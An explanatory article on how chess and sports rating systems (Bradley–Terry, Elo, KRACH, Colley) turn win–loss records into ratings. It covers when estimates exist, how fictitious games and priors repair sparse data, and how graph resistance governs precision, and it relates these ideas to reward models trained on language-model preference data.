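# Chess and sports rating systems and their lessons for sparse preference data

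## How do wins and losses become ratings?

A rating system turns a record of contests into one number per competitor. The gap between two ratings represents the chance that one competitor would beat the other, so a rating list shows how far the first player leads the second as well as their order. Chess federations use ratings to award titles, and online games use them to match players of similar skill. Statisticians call the underlying problem paired comparison. It comes up wherever people find it easier to choose between two things than to score one, as with wines, fonts or school essays. Over the last decade, developers of language models have adopted the same methods. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the choices in training.

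### Who has met whom

Suppose five chess players have played 22 games among themselves, none of them drawn.

| Pair | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana – Boris | 12 | 9–3 |
| Boris – Chen | 3 | 2–1 |
| Boris – Emil | 5 | 4–1 |
| Chen – Dana | 2 | 1–1 |

A comparison graph has a dot for each player and a line between any two who have met. The graph for these five players is sparse, because only four of the ten possible pairs have met. It is also uneven, since Boris played in 20 of the 22 games and Dana in two. But it is connected, meaning that a chain of games joins any two players, and a common ranking would be impossible without this.

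The classic mathematical case is the round robin, where everyone plays everyone. This requires too many games as the number of competitors grows. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning applications with hundreds of thousands of items and few comparisons for each.

Raw percentages are misleading on a graph like this. Dana has scored 50% and Boris 45%, but Dana only broke even against Chen, whom Boris beat, and Boris played twelve games against Ana, the strongest of the five players. A fair rating has to account for the strength of the opponents, which is also unknown.

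### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way out is to estimate all the strengths at once. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a strength uᵢ and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in strength, written σ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. Strength is measured in logits, and a gap of one logit gives the stronger side a 73% chance, while a gap of two gives it 88%.

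The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that i beats j are exp(uᵢ − uⱼ) to 1, so odds multiply along a chain. If Ana is a 3-to-1 favourite against Boris, and Boris is a 2-to-1 favourite against Chen, then Ana is a 6-to-1 favourite against Chen. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, go through the statistician I. J. Good's 1955 argument for the converse, that requiring odds to multiply like this, with one strength per player, leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

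To estimate the strengths, one asks which values would have made the actual results most probable. If the games are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its games. This product, as a function of the strengths, is the likelihood, and it is easier to handle as a logarithm:

log-likelihood = sum over all games of log σ(u of the winner − u of the loser)

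The strengths that make this sum largest are the maximum likelihood estimate. A player who has won every game has no finite estimate, a problem the next section covers. The five players' graph has no loops, so the four gaps can match the four scores exactly, and we can work them out by hand. With Boris at 0, Ana is at ln 3, or 1.10 logits, Chen and Dana are at −0.69, and Emil is at −1.39. Boris is now above Dana, as he should be. Ana and Dana have never met, but the model makes Ana a 6-to-1 favourite, which is an 86% chance of winning.

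When the pairings form a loop, there may be no set of strengths that matches every score. The fitted strengths make Chen a 2-to-1 favourite over Emil, so if the two now played and Emil won most of the games, no strengths could match all five scores. The maximum likelihood estimate would still make each player's expected number of wins equal the actual number, though the scores against individual opponents might be off. This is because the derivative of one game's log-likelihood term with respect to uᵢ is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of a win, and at the maximum these differences sum to zero over each player's games.

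*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a real food-tasting test of four variants of one product. Tasters compared variants 1 and 2 140 times and four of the other five pairs between 54 and 63 times each. Variant 1 won 28 of its comparisons with variant 2, where the fitted strengths imply about 24. It won correspondingly fewer than implied against variants 3 and 4, so its fitted total matches its actual total of 66 wins. The fitted strengths also give variant 3 a 62% chance of beating variant 4, although no taster compared the two.

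Predictions like this one are possible because the model uses so few numbers. Four gaps determine all ten pairwise chances among five players. As Fang and colleagues note, the model therefore cannot represent a rock–paper–scissors pattern, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. Whether this matters depends on the data. Bradley found no sign of misfit in the taste test, and reported that the model usually did well on food and consumer data. Where it failed, one of the items often had some quality that the others lacked.

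### From logits to Elo points

The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same constant, such as 100, to every strength leaves the predicted chances unchanged. Results therefore can't determine the overall level of the scale, and people have chosen it in different ways. Bradley made the exponentials of the strengths sum to 1, and many statisticians now make the logits sum to 0. American chess players already regarded 2000 as the mark of a strong club player when modern ratings arrived. Among recent evaluations of language models, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres its scale on 1500 and *PsychePass* (2026) starts from 100.

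The unit is a matter of convention too. Chess ratings use Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the usual formula for the expected score E of a player rated R against an opponent rated Rₒ is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − Rₒ)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. Since 10 is exp(ln 10), a gap of d points equals d × ln 10 / 400 logits, and one logit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. The 400 comes from the US federation's existing practice of treating 200 points as the width of a class of players. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explains that putting twice that figure in the formula gives a player one class above the opponent an expected score of about 76%, close to three in four. With Boris at 1500, the other four players are rated 1691 for Ana, 1380 for Chen and Dana, and 1259 for Emil.

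Elo began with the normal curve rather than the logistic, though the two hardly differ in the middle of the range. The international federation, FIDE (2023), still publishes a table whose values follow the normal curve, with an expected score of 0.92 at a rating gap of 400 points. The logistic formula, which the US federation uses, gives 0.91.

### One result at a time

Federations do not usually solve for everyone's strength at once. They adjust the existing ratings as results come in, by Elo's rule:

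R′ = R + K(S − E)

Here R is the old rating, R′ is the new one, S is the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), and E is the expected score. K, the K-factor, sets how far one result can move a rating. Say a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800, and K is 20 for both. The weaker player's expected score was 0.24, so that player gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or 15.2 points, and the opponent loses the same amount. If the favourite had won, the favourite would have gained only 4.8 points and the weaker player would have lost 4.8.

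Choosing K means judging how much to trust the old rating. FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games, at 20 for most players below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has once reached 2400. It adds up S − E over a month's games and multiplies the total by K. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives a smoother American rule, in which K equals 800 divided by the sum of the games in the current event and an "effective" number of earlier games, which never exceeds 50. In a four-game event, K is 33 for a player with 20 effective games and 15 for one with 50.

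In Elo's rule, S − E is the derivative given above, the slope of one game's log-likelihood with respect to the player's strength. Each update therefore moves both ratings a small step in the direction that increases the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the latest game. This is stochastic gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood, with K as the learning rate. In logits the step is K divided by 174, so, as *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) notes, the customary range of 10 to 40 corresponds to learning rates of about 0.06 to 0.23. The equivalence holds for the logistic version of the rule. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that under the normal curve the true gradient has an extra factor, which varies with the rating gap and which Elo's original rule left out.

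### Updating against refitting

The two approaches can produce quite different rating gaps from the same results. Suppose Ana's twelve games with Boris are rated on their own, with both players starting at 1500 and K = 20 applied after each game. If Ana wins nine and then loses three, they finish about 65 points apart. If the three losses come first, the gap is about 111. A maximum likelihood fit gives 191 in either case, because it doesn't depend on the order of the games.

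When a player has a short record, sequential updating leaves their rating close to where it started and gives the latest games more weight than earlier ones. It also never revises past updates. If Ana beats an unknown player listed at 1500 who later proves to be a 2000 player, she keeps the modest gain she made that day, whereas a refit would revise her rating along with the opponent's.

Elo's rule still made sense for chess, because people improve and decline, so recent games deserve more weight, and in 1960 nobody could have refitted the ratings of tens of thousands of members after every weekend. The rule also uses data efficiently when games are plentiful. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and strengths stay fixed, Elo learns them at a rate competitive with the best known methods. Refitting makes the most sense when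 the items do not change and the whole record is available, as with a fixed set of language models or written answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends refitting in such cases for that reason.

Bradley starts the four food variants at equal strengths, then repeatedly updates each strength by dividing the variant's wins by a weighted count of its comparisons. The weights come from the current strengths. About ten rounds are usually enough for four-decimal accuracy.

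### Where the model came from

That procedure is older than Bradley's work. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published both the model and the algorithm in 1929, in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem in probability"). He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, and he tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* (scholars disagree by a year on the date of Zermelo's paper), the tournament's winner, Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to thank Zermelo. Little work on the problem followed for about 25 years.

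Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952 through work on food preferences. In one of their examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. The diets looked much alike in the pooled judgements, but one judge had preferred the first diet in only one comparison out of ten, and the other in seven. Combining several people's preferences into one scale can hide this kind of disagreement.

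Elo took charge of the US chess federation's rating committee in 1959. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and FIDE followed in 1970. Glickman found no citation of Zermelo by Elo or the leading researchers of the 1950s, and thinks they may not have known of Zermelo's work.

### The same formula in preference data

A preference dataset for a language model is closer to Bradley and Terry's pork than to chess, since its labels record what people like. A made-up record looks like this:

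| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a six-year-old. |
| Response A | Sunlight is a mix of colours. The air bounces the blue part around the most, so blue reaches your eyes from all over the sky. |
| Response B | The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, whose intensity varies inversely with the fourth power of wavelength. |
| Label | A preferred |

The developer uses many such records to train a reward model, a neural network r that reads a prompt x together with a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Fang and colleagues write the chance that people prefer one response to another as σ of the difference between their scores, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(x, y) in place of u. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels. For one record that is

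loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

Suppose the network scores response A at 1.3 and response B at 0.5, and the annotator chooses A. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance of that choice, so the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17. As in Elo's rule, more surprising results produce larger corrections. Here, the label for A pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − 0.69.

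After a chess game, the federation changes the two players' ratings. A reward model, however, doesn't store a separate rating for each response. It computes every score from the same weights, so training it on a label that compares two responses also shifts the scores of responses that no annotator has seen.

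## When do results determine ratings at all?

In the example of the five chess players, both sides of every pairing had won at least one game. If Ana had won all twelve of her games with Boris, the maximum likelihood fit would have failed. A gap of 5 logits makes her expected score 11.92 out of 12, and a gap of 10 makes it 11.9995, but no finite gap makes it 12. Raising her rating always makes the record more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Perfect records are the most obvious cause of this failure, but it can also happen when everyone has both won and lost.

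### Ford's condition

The American mathematician Lester Ford Jr. worked out in 1957 exactly when the estimates exist. The win graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game. The maximum likelihood estimate is finite, and unique apart from the arbitrary level of the scale, exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any player to any other. Equivalently, however one splits the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so it adds an arrow in each direction.

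Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a short argument that Ford's condition is necessary. Suppose one group has won every game against the other. Adding 0.69 logits to everyone in the winning group doubles their odds in all of those games and leaves the chances within each group unchanged. This makes the record more probable, and the step can be repeated forever, so no set of strengths is best. The condition is also sufficient. If the gap between some players grows without limit, the players split into an upper and a lower group that move ever further apart. Under Ford's condition, someone in the lower group has beaten someone in the upper. The probability of that upset falls towards zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole record, so the best strengths must be finite distances apart.

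Ordinary connectedness is a weaker requirement than strong connection. Hunter shows that it guarantees at most one best set of rating gaps, while strong connection guarantees that one exists. Only n − 1 games are needed to connect n players, but strong connection takes at least n decisive games because every player needs a win and a loss.

Results may not determine ratings even when every team has at least one win and one loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example with four teams. Teams a and b play each other twice and win one game each, and so do c and d. In the only other game, a beats c. Because the first pair has won every game between the two pairs, the maximum likelihood fit puts a and b infinitely far above c and d.

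The condition can also fail in long records. Hunter fitted an extension of the model that handles whole finishing orders to the 36 NASCAR races of 2002, and had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered. Even when the condition is met, the estimates can be unreliable. P. Jones came fourth in his only race, and his estimated rating was about two logits above that of Mark Martin, who had averaged twelfth place over all 36. Hunter also warns against treating the usual standard errors as true standard deviations, because under the model any driver could have had a perfect or winless record, which would make that driver's estimate infinite.

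### Six players and five games

Suppose A beat B, B beat C, C beat A, D lost its only game to A, and E beat F in the only game that either of them played. Writing each player's strength in lower case, the likelihood is

σ(a − b) × σ(b − c) × σ(c − a) × σ(a − d) × σ(e − f)

The gaps in the first three factors add up to zero, and the product of those factors is largest when all three gaps are zero. The model then gives each of those results a 50% chance, so the product is 1/8. The fourth factor keeps rising towards 1 as D's strength falls, so D's estimate goes to minus infinity. The fifth rises towards 1 as E's strength increases relative to F's. The whole likelihood can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1/8 but never reach it.

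A separate problem is that the results don't show how A, B, C and D compare with E and F. Adding 3 logits to the ratings of all four players, or subtracting 3, changes none of the five factors.

| Pairing | Gap | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C among themselves | 0 | 50% |
| A, B or C against D | infinite | 100% |
| E against F | infinite | 100% |
| A, B, C or D against E or F | undetermined | anything from 0 to 100% |

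B never played D, but B beat C, who beat A, who beat D, and this chain gives B a 100% chance of beating D. Of the 15 possible pairings, only three have a finite estimate and eight have none. If each response had its own rating, a preference dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair would consist entirely of pairs like E and F.

A computer program may print finite ratings even when no finite estimates exist. Newton's method, a standard way to maximise a likelihood, widens the gap between E and F by about one logit at every step. Starting from zero, the gap is 11.2 logits (about 1,950 Elo points) after ten steps and 21.2 logits after twenty, so a program that stops after a fixed number of steps prints a rating that depends on that number. Butler and Whelan found that when a fitting procedure hits its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist.

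### Reporting only what the results determine

Before fitting anything, Butler and Whelan check every pair of players for these cases. They test whether a chain of wins leads from the first player to the second, and whether one leads back. If chains run in both directions, the two players belong to the same group and the gap between their ratings is finite. If a chain runs in only one direction, the player at its start has an estimated 100% chance of beating the other. If no chain connects them, the results don't determine the chance. A standard algorithm does all the checks in time proportional to the cube of the number of players.

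The next step is to discard the games between different groups and fit the Bradley–Terry model within each group. This doesn't change the answer, because the discarded games have a fitted probability of 1 and don't affect any finite estimate. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. In the example, A, B and C form one group of equals ranked above D, and E is ranked above F, but the two chains are not ranked against each other.

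Leagues need a single list, so Butler and Whelan also define a round-robin winning percentage, which is the share of games a team would expect to win if it played everyone equally often. To calculate it, they set undetermined chances to 50%, and they call the resulting order "somewhat arbitrary". Among the six players, for example, A, B, C and E all come out at 60%, F at 40% and D at 20%. F ranks above D only because D has three opponents known to be better and F has one, and their chances against everyone else are set to 50%.

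### Fictitious games in college hockey

The more common repair is to add made-up results. Kenneth Butler had done this himself in Ken's Ratings for American College Hockey, or KRACH, which he published on a hockey mailing list in 1993. KRACH is the Bradley–Terry model with the exponentials of the strengths as ratings, so a team rated 300 is a 3-to-1 favourite over a team rated 100. In the early version, every team also had one tied game against the same fictitious team. The tie counted as half a win and half a loss, so it linked every team to that opponent in both directions, which satisfies Ford's condition whatever the real results are.

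According to *KRACH Ratings for D1 College Hockey (2013-2014)*, the disadvantage was that the fictitious team kept affecting the ratings after it was no longer needed. The later version drops it and runs the chain test instead. The page compares the test to arguing that the last-place team is better than the champions because it beat someone who beat someone who beat them. By the end of a season the test almost always succeeds, because 60 teams play about 30 to 40 games each, as Whelan and Wodon report in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020). The one recent exception the KRACH page mentions is Fairfield, which lost all 23 of its eligible games in its first season in the top division.

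A few wins can strongly affect the ratings in such a system. *A Proposed Modification to the NCAA Selection Criteria* describes a season in which Quinnipiac, the best team in the new MAAC conference, had 20 wins, 5 losses and 3 ties. The official index, which averages a team's winning percentage with those of its opponents and their opponents, ranked Quinnipiac 11th of 54 teams. KRACH ranked it 44th. MAAC teams had played nine games against established conferences without a win, but they had beaten Niagara once and Army and Air Force four times, all three from another conference. Any chain of wins from the MAAC to the top of the table had to include at least one of those five games.

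Other leagues still use the fictitious team, at least early in the season. The USPHL, an American junior league, uses KRACH to seed its 2026–27 national championship and plans to remove the fictitious team once no unbeaten teams remain. *The Z-Ratings Center*, which has applied the same model to basketball and lacrosse, gives the fictitious ties less weight as the season goes on and drops them once every team has either a tie or both a win and a loss. Both rules can drop the fictitious games before the real results determine the ratings, as Butler and Whelan's four teams show, though this will rarely matter in a full league schedule. In chess, FIDE adds two hypothetical draws when it calculates a newcomer's first rating, and the US federation has a special procedure for players with only wins or only losses.

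### Solving the example again

Give each of the six players one tie against a fictitious opponent rated 1500. At the best fit, each player's real wins plus half a point must equal the expected score over all games, real and fictitious. For E and F, whose strengths lie at equal distances above and below the reference, this gives

1½ = σ(e) + σ(2e)

The solution is e = 0.756, so E is 131 points above 1500 and F is 131 points below. The corresponding equations for the others complete the list: E 1631, A 1574, B and C 1537, F 1369, D 1344.

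A rating list computed with fictitious games looks like any other, so readers can't tell which ratings depend on those games. A good way to find out is to change the weight of the fictitious games, solve again, and see which ratings change.

| Chance that | No repair | One-tenth of a tie | One tie | Two ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beats C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A beats B | 50% | 51% | 55% | 56% |
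| A beats D | 100% | 96% | 79% | 72% |
| E beats F | 100% | 97% | 82% | 74% |
| E beats A | undetermined | 74% | 58% | 55% |

B and C are equal because of the data, and they stay equal in every version. A's small lead over B comes from the repair, which makes D's strength finite. A then gets some credit for beating D, whereas it would get none for beating an infinitely weak D. The results put D below A and F below E, but the size of each gap depends on the repair. With one real game, E's estimated chance of beating F can be anywhere from 74% to 97%, depending on how many imaginary games one adds.

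E's lead over A is entirely an artefact of the fictitious games, and it grows as those games are given less weight. As the weight approaches zero, E and F move apart evenly around 1500, so E's rating rises without limit. In the other group, D falls away from the rest, while A, B and C never rise more than about 120 points above 1500. The predicted chance that E beats A therefore approaches 100%, although no real game connects them. Someone who adds a tiny fictitious tie just to make the software run, expecting it to have no effect, would get a very confident prediction that no real result supports. *Build Your Own Rankings*, an online KRACH calculator, lets users vary the number of fictitious ties, with suggested values of 0, 1 or 2.

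### The Colley matrix

American college football has even fewer games from which to rate teams. Wesley Colley designed a rating method that became one of the computer rankings used to choose the two teams for the national title game. When he described it in *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method*, 117 teams each played about 11 games, roughly a tenth of a full round robin.

Colley starts from a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which rates a team with w wins in n games at (1 + w)/(2 + n) instead of w/n. A team that has not played gets ½. One win gives 2/3 and one loss 1/3, where plain winning percentages would give 100% and 0%. To allow for strength of schedule, Colley rewrites the wins as (w − l)/2 + n/2, where l is the number of losses, and then replaces the ½ that each game contributes to the second term with the opponent's actual rating. The result is one linear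 equation per team:

(2 + nᵢ)rᵢ − (sum of the opponents' ratings, one for each game) = 1 + (wᵢ − lᵢ)/2

In matrix form the left-hand side is (2I + L)r. I is the identity matrix, and L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each team's number of games on the diagonal and minus the number of meetings between each pair elsewhere. For any vector x,

xᵀ(2I + L)x = 2 × (sum of xᵢ²) + (sum over games of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²)

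This is positive unless x is zero, so the equations have exactly one solution for any schedule and any results. L alone would not give a unique solution, because adding a constant to every rating in a connected group leaves Lr unchanged. Manschot's *A Modification of the Colley Matrix Method* accordingly finds that the matrix no longer has full rank in a version built on pure winning percentages.

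For the six players, Colley's equations give E 0.625, A 0.583, B and C 0.528, F 0.375 and D 0.361. The order is the same as with the fictitious ties because the two methods are closely related. Replacing the logistic curve with its tangent at zero, σ(x) ≈ ½ + x/4, turns the Bradley–Terry equations with two fictitious ties per player into exactly Colley's equations, with r = ½ + u/4. Both methods put E above A because of the same assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that E belongs above A.

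*Statistics of Colley's Ranking Methodology* (2017) criticizes the method for producing some ratings below 0 or above 1, which make no sense as probabilities. This can happen because the straight line, unlike the logistic curve, doesn't level off. For the same reason, it never requires an infinite gap, so Colley's method would give a finite answer for E and F even without the added 2. The 2 fixes the overall level and puts unconnected groups on a common scale. Colley did not regard it as a substitute for games, and his method ignores all matches against teams from lower divisions because there are too few links to rate those teams sensibly.

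### What makes a good prior?

Adding fictitious games amounts to choosing a prior, a probability distribution for the strengths before any results are in. The fitted ratings are then the strengths that maximise the prior times the likelihood. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017), John Whelan, Butler's co-author, sets four requirements for a prior meant to rate teams on their results alone:

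1. Swapping two teams should make no difference.
2. Swapping winning and losing should simply turn the ratings upside down.
3. The prior should be a proper distribution, with a total probability of 1.
4. Adding a team that plays nobody should not change what the prior implies about the others.

A flat prior, under which all strengths are equally likely, fails the third requirement. It adds nothing to the likelihood, so the infinite estimates stay infinite. The Dirichlet prior, which treats the exponentials of the strengths as shares of a fixed total, fails the second. Three others fail the fourth, including the Jeffreys prior, a standard general-purpose choice. With two teams, the Jeffreys prior gives a 25% chance that they will split two games. If a third team joins the league and plays no one, that chance falls to about 22%.

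Two families pass all four tests. One gives every team's strength the same independent normal distribution. The other uses a bell-shaped relative of the logistic curve and is equivalent to giving every team η wins and η losses against an average opponent. Butler's single tie corresponds to η = ½, and the two ties underlying Colley's method correspond to η = 1. These priors have standard deviations of 3.14 and 1.81 logits, or about 546 and 315 Elo points. A single tie is therefore a very weak assumption about how much players differ, but it still largely determines the ratings listed for E and F.

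The two families behave differently for exceptional teams. In Whelan and Wodon's equations for both, fictitious games pull on a team by at most η wins, however strong the team is. The normal prior's pull grows in proportion to the team's distance from average, so it restrains the best and worst teams more.

Whelan's requirements don't determine how wide the prior should be. They are also requirements of fairness, and the first one rules out using last season's results or a player's age, which a forecaster would want to include. The requirements don't make comparisons between isolated groups meaningful either. A prior centred on one value for everybody assumes that the groups are equal on average, and only games between the groups can correct that assumption.

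### Why Elo never reports a failure

Elo's rule gives finite ratings even when the likelihood has no unique maximum, because each update starts from two existing ratings and moves them by less than K points. If the six players all start at 1500, with K = 20 and the games in the order listed, their final ratings, rounded to the nearest point, are E 1510, A 1509, B and C 1500, and D and F 1490. The gap between E and F is now 20 points instead of infinite, and the gap between E and A, previously undetermined, is less than one point.

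These numbers come mostly from the starting rating, which works as an unstated prior. If E went on to beat F a hundred times in a row, the gap would grow to about 530 points and keep growing ever more slowly, but nothing in the ratings would show that the maximum likelihood gap had been infinite since the first game. A federation that publishes Elo ratings therefore has to check separately for chains of wins to know which gaps the results determine.

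## How precisely can two players be compared through others?

Even when the results determine the gap between two players, the estimate can be very uncertain. The maximum likelihood fit to the five players' games made Ana a 6-to-1 favourite over Dana, whom she had never played. But the chain between them included only three games between Boris and Chen and two between Chen and Dana, and one different result in either pairing would have changed the odds a great deal. The uncertainty depends on the whole comparison graph and is easiest to calculate with the theory of electrical circuits.

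### How much one game reveals

An estimate is precise when the log-likelihood curves sharply around its peak. For one game, the curvature with respect to the rating gap is p(1 − p), where p is either player's chance of winning. Statisticians call this curvature the game's information. It is largest, at 1/4, when the players are evenly matched. At a gap of 400 points it is 0.083, about a third as much.

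The information from repeated games adds up, and the variance of the estimated gap is one divided by the total information. After m games between equals, the variance is 4/m, so the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 2/√m logits. This is 0.2 logits, or 35 Elo points, after a hundred games, and 2 logits, or 347 points, after one game. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the figure for one game is only an illustration (the maximum likelihood gap after one game is infinite). One-game figures are still useful for comparing schedules, because playing every game a hundred times would divide all the standard errors by ten, leaving their ratios unchanged.

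Suppose two players have never met, but each has played the same third player once. The estimated gap between them is the difference between two estimates with independent errors, so the variances add up to 8, and the standard error is 491 points. Twenty common opponents give twenty independent estimates of this kind, and their average has a variance of 8/20, or 0.4, and a standard error of 110 points.

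| What links two equal players | Variance | Standard error (logits) | Standard error (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 4 | 2.00 | 347 |
| One common opponent | 8 | 2.83 | 491 |
| A chain of three games | 12 | 3.46 | 602 |
| Twenty common opponents | 0.4 | 0.63 | 110 |
| Ten direct games | 0.4 | 0.63 | 110 |

The twenty common opponents take 40 games to provide the same precision as ten direct ones.

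### The electrical picture

Electrical resistors combine in the same way. Resistances add when resistors are connected in a row, and conductances (one divided by the resistance) add when resistors are connected side by side. So we can treat each game as a resistor with conductance p(1 − p). The variance of the estimated gap between two players is then the effective resistance between them, meaning the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network.

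Most comparison graphs are too tangled to reduce to rows and parallel paths. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, sets out the general calculation, which has three steps:

1. Write down the graph Laplacian L as in Colley's method, but with the total conductance of the games in place of their number.
2. Feed one unit of current into the network at player i and take it out at player j. The voltages v solve Lv = eᵢ − eⱼ, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 for player i and zeros for everyone else.
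3. Subtract the voltage at j from the voltage at i. The difference is the effective resistance Rᵢⱼ.

In a single formula,

Rᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ)

Here L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which takes the place of an ordinary inverse because L has none.

For two equal players A and B who have each played C once, voltages of 8 at A, 4 at C and 0 at B solve the equations. The current from A to C is (8 − 4)/4 = 1, and the current from C to B is also 1, so the resistance between A and B is 8, as before.

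The method works because L is also the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood, which measures curvature in every direction. Chen notes that the effective resistance is the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have, and proves that maximum likelihood comes close to it when there are enough games. Chen also cites Rayleigh's monotonicity law, which states that adding a conductor never increases the resistance between any two points. In this approximation, an extra game between any two players therefore never makes any gap less certain.

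The conductors between Ana and Dana lie in a row, so their resistances add. At the fitted strengths, the twelve games between Ana and Boris have a resistance of 0.44, the three between Boris and Chen 1.5, and the two between Chen and Dana 2. The total is 3.94, and its square root gives a standard error of 1.99 logits, or 345 points, which is more than the estimated lead of 311. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way and should contain the true gap in 95% of repetitions. Here it puts Ana's chance of winning between 11% and more than 99%. Ten more games between Ana and Boris would reduce the standard error only to about 336 points, while a single game between Ana and Dana would reduce it to about 283.

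### Why counting games misleads

Imagine two chess clubs of 21 players, all equally strong. Everyone plays each clubmate ten times, which makes 200 games per player. The only link between the clubs is one game between one member of each.

The standard error of the rating gap between two clubmates is 34 points. For two players from different clubs who did not play in the one game linking the clubs, it is 351 points, because any comparison between them depends on that game. Doubling the number of games inside both clubs would take 4,200 more games and lower this error only to 349 points, while one more game between the two players who linked the clubs would lower it to 250.

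A rating list that bases its error margins on each player's number of games will therefore badly understate the uncertainty in comparisons between distantly connected players. Simulations in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) show this effect, although they were designed to test a more general theory. Each simulation divided 201 equally strong players into a row of groups, and each player played once against everyone else in their own group and the neighbouring groups. The 95% interval for the rating gap between two players used only the information in those two players' own games. With five large groups, the intervals comparing a player in the first group with other players contained the true gap 95% of the time on average. With 34 groups of about six players, that average fell to 59%, counting as misses the 4% of runs in which no finite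 estimates existed. Coverage was still 92% for two players in the first group, but the intervals for more distant players left out the uncertainty that builds up along the row.

Who plays whom can affect precision more than the number of games does. Suppose 101 equal players are matched in 100 pairings, each played 100 times, for 10,000 games in total. If one player meets all the others, the standard error of the rating difference between any two of those others is 49 points. If the players form a line and each plays only their neighbours, the standard error between the two ends is 347 points. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that when each pair plays many games, the achievable error grows with the square root of the resistance, and that no method can do substantially better.

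Chess players mostly meet others of similar strength, but a beginner and a grandmaster can still be compared on a usable scale without playing each other, provided that there are many overlapping links between them and enough games on each. According to Chen's results, if n players stand in a row and each plays everyone within r places, two players at opposite ends are almost as easy to compare as two neighbours once r reaches about √n. For 10,000 players, that is roughly 100 places. The error bound also depends on the largest strength gap between players who meet, not on the gap between the best and the worst.

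Counting games does work as a measure of precision when the graph of games is well mixed. If two players have dᵢ and dⱼ opponents, all of equal strength and each met once, the variance of their estimated rating difference is close to 4(1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ). For two players with twenty games each, the standard error is about 110 points, the same as with twenty common opponents, even if they have no opponent in common.

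### How many games do n players need?

An organiser who chooses the pairings can connect 1,000 players with 999 games. If the pairings are random, it takes about ½ n ln n different pairings for n players, or roughly 3,450 here, before everyone is likely to be connected. Each player then has about seven opponents on average.

Even that isn't enough to give every player a finite rating. A player with seven games against equals has a 1-in-64 chance of winning or losing them all, so about 16 players in 1,000 would have no finite estimate. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, simulated random schedules at this threshold for 1,000 to 15,000 equal players. Ford's condition failed in all 1,000 runs at each size.

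They also proved that if each pair meets with a probability of at least (ln n)³/n, where n is the number of players, the largest error in the maximum likelihood estimates of the players' strengths shrinks to zero as n grows. For 1,000 players, this means about 330 opponents each. In simulations at that density, the largest error averaged 48% on the odds scale. With 15,000 players and 889 opponents each, it averaged 32%.

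Earlier proofs had relied on common opponents, which become rare in a sparse schedule, so Han and Ye's team used chains of opponents. Their argument starts with the player whose strength the fit overestimates most. The fit must predict this player's actual number of wins, and it would predict too many unless some of the player's opponents were overestimated almost as much. The same applies to those opponents, so the set of overestimated players grows until it includes more than half of all players. A second set, starting from the most underestimated player, grows in the same way. The two sets must therefore overlap, and a player in both can't be rated far too high and far too low at once, so the largest and smallest errors must be close together.

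According to Fang and colleagues, proofs published in 2019 and 2022 reduced the requirement to a constant multiple of (ln n)/n, the best possible order. The total number of games then grows like n log n. They count 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses in the preference dataset HH-RLHF. Random pairing would need about two million comparisons just to connect that many items.

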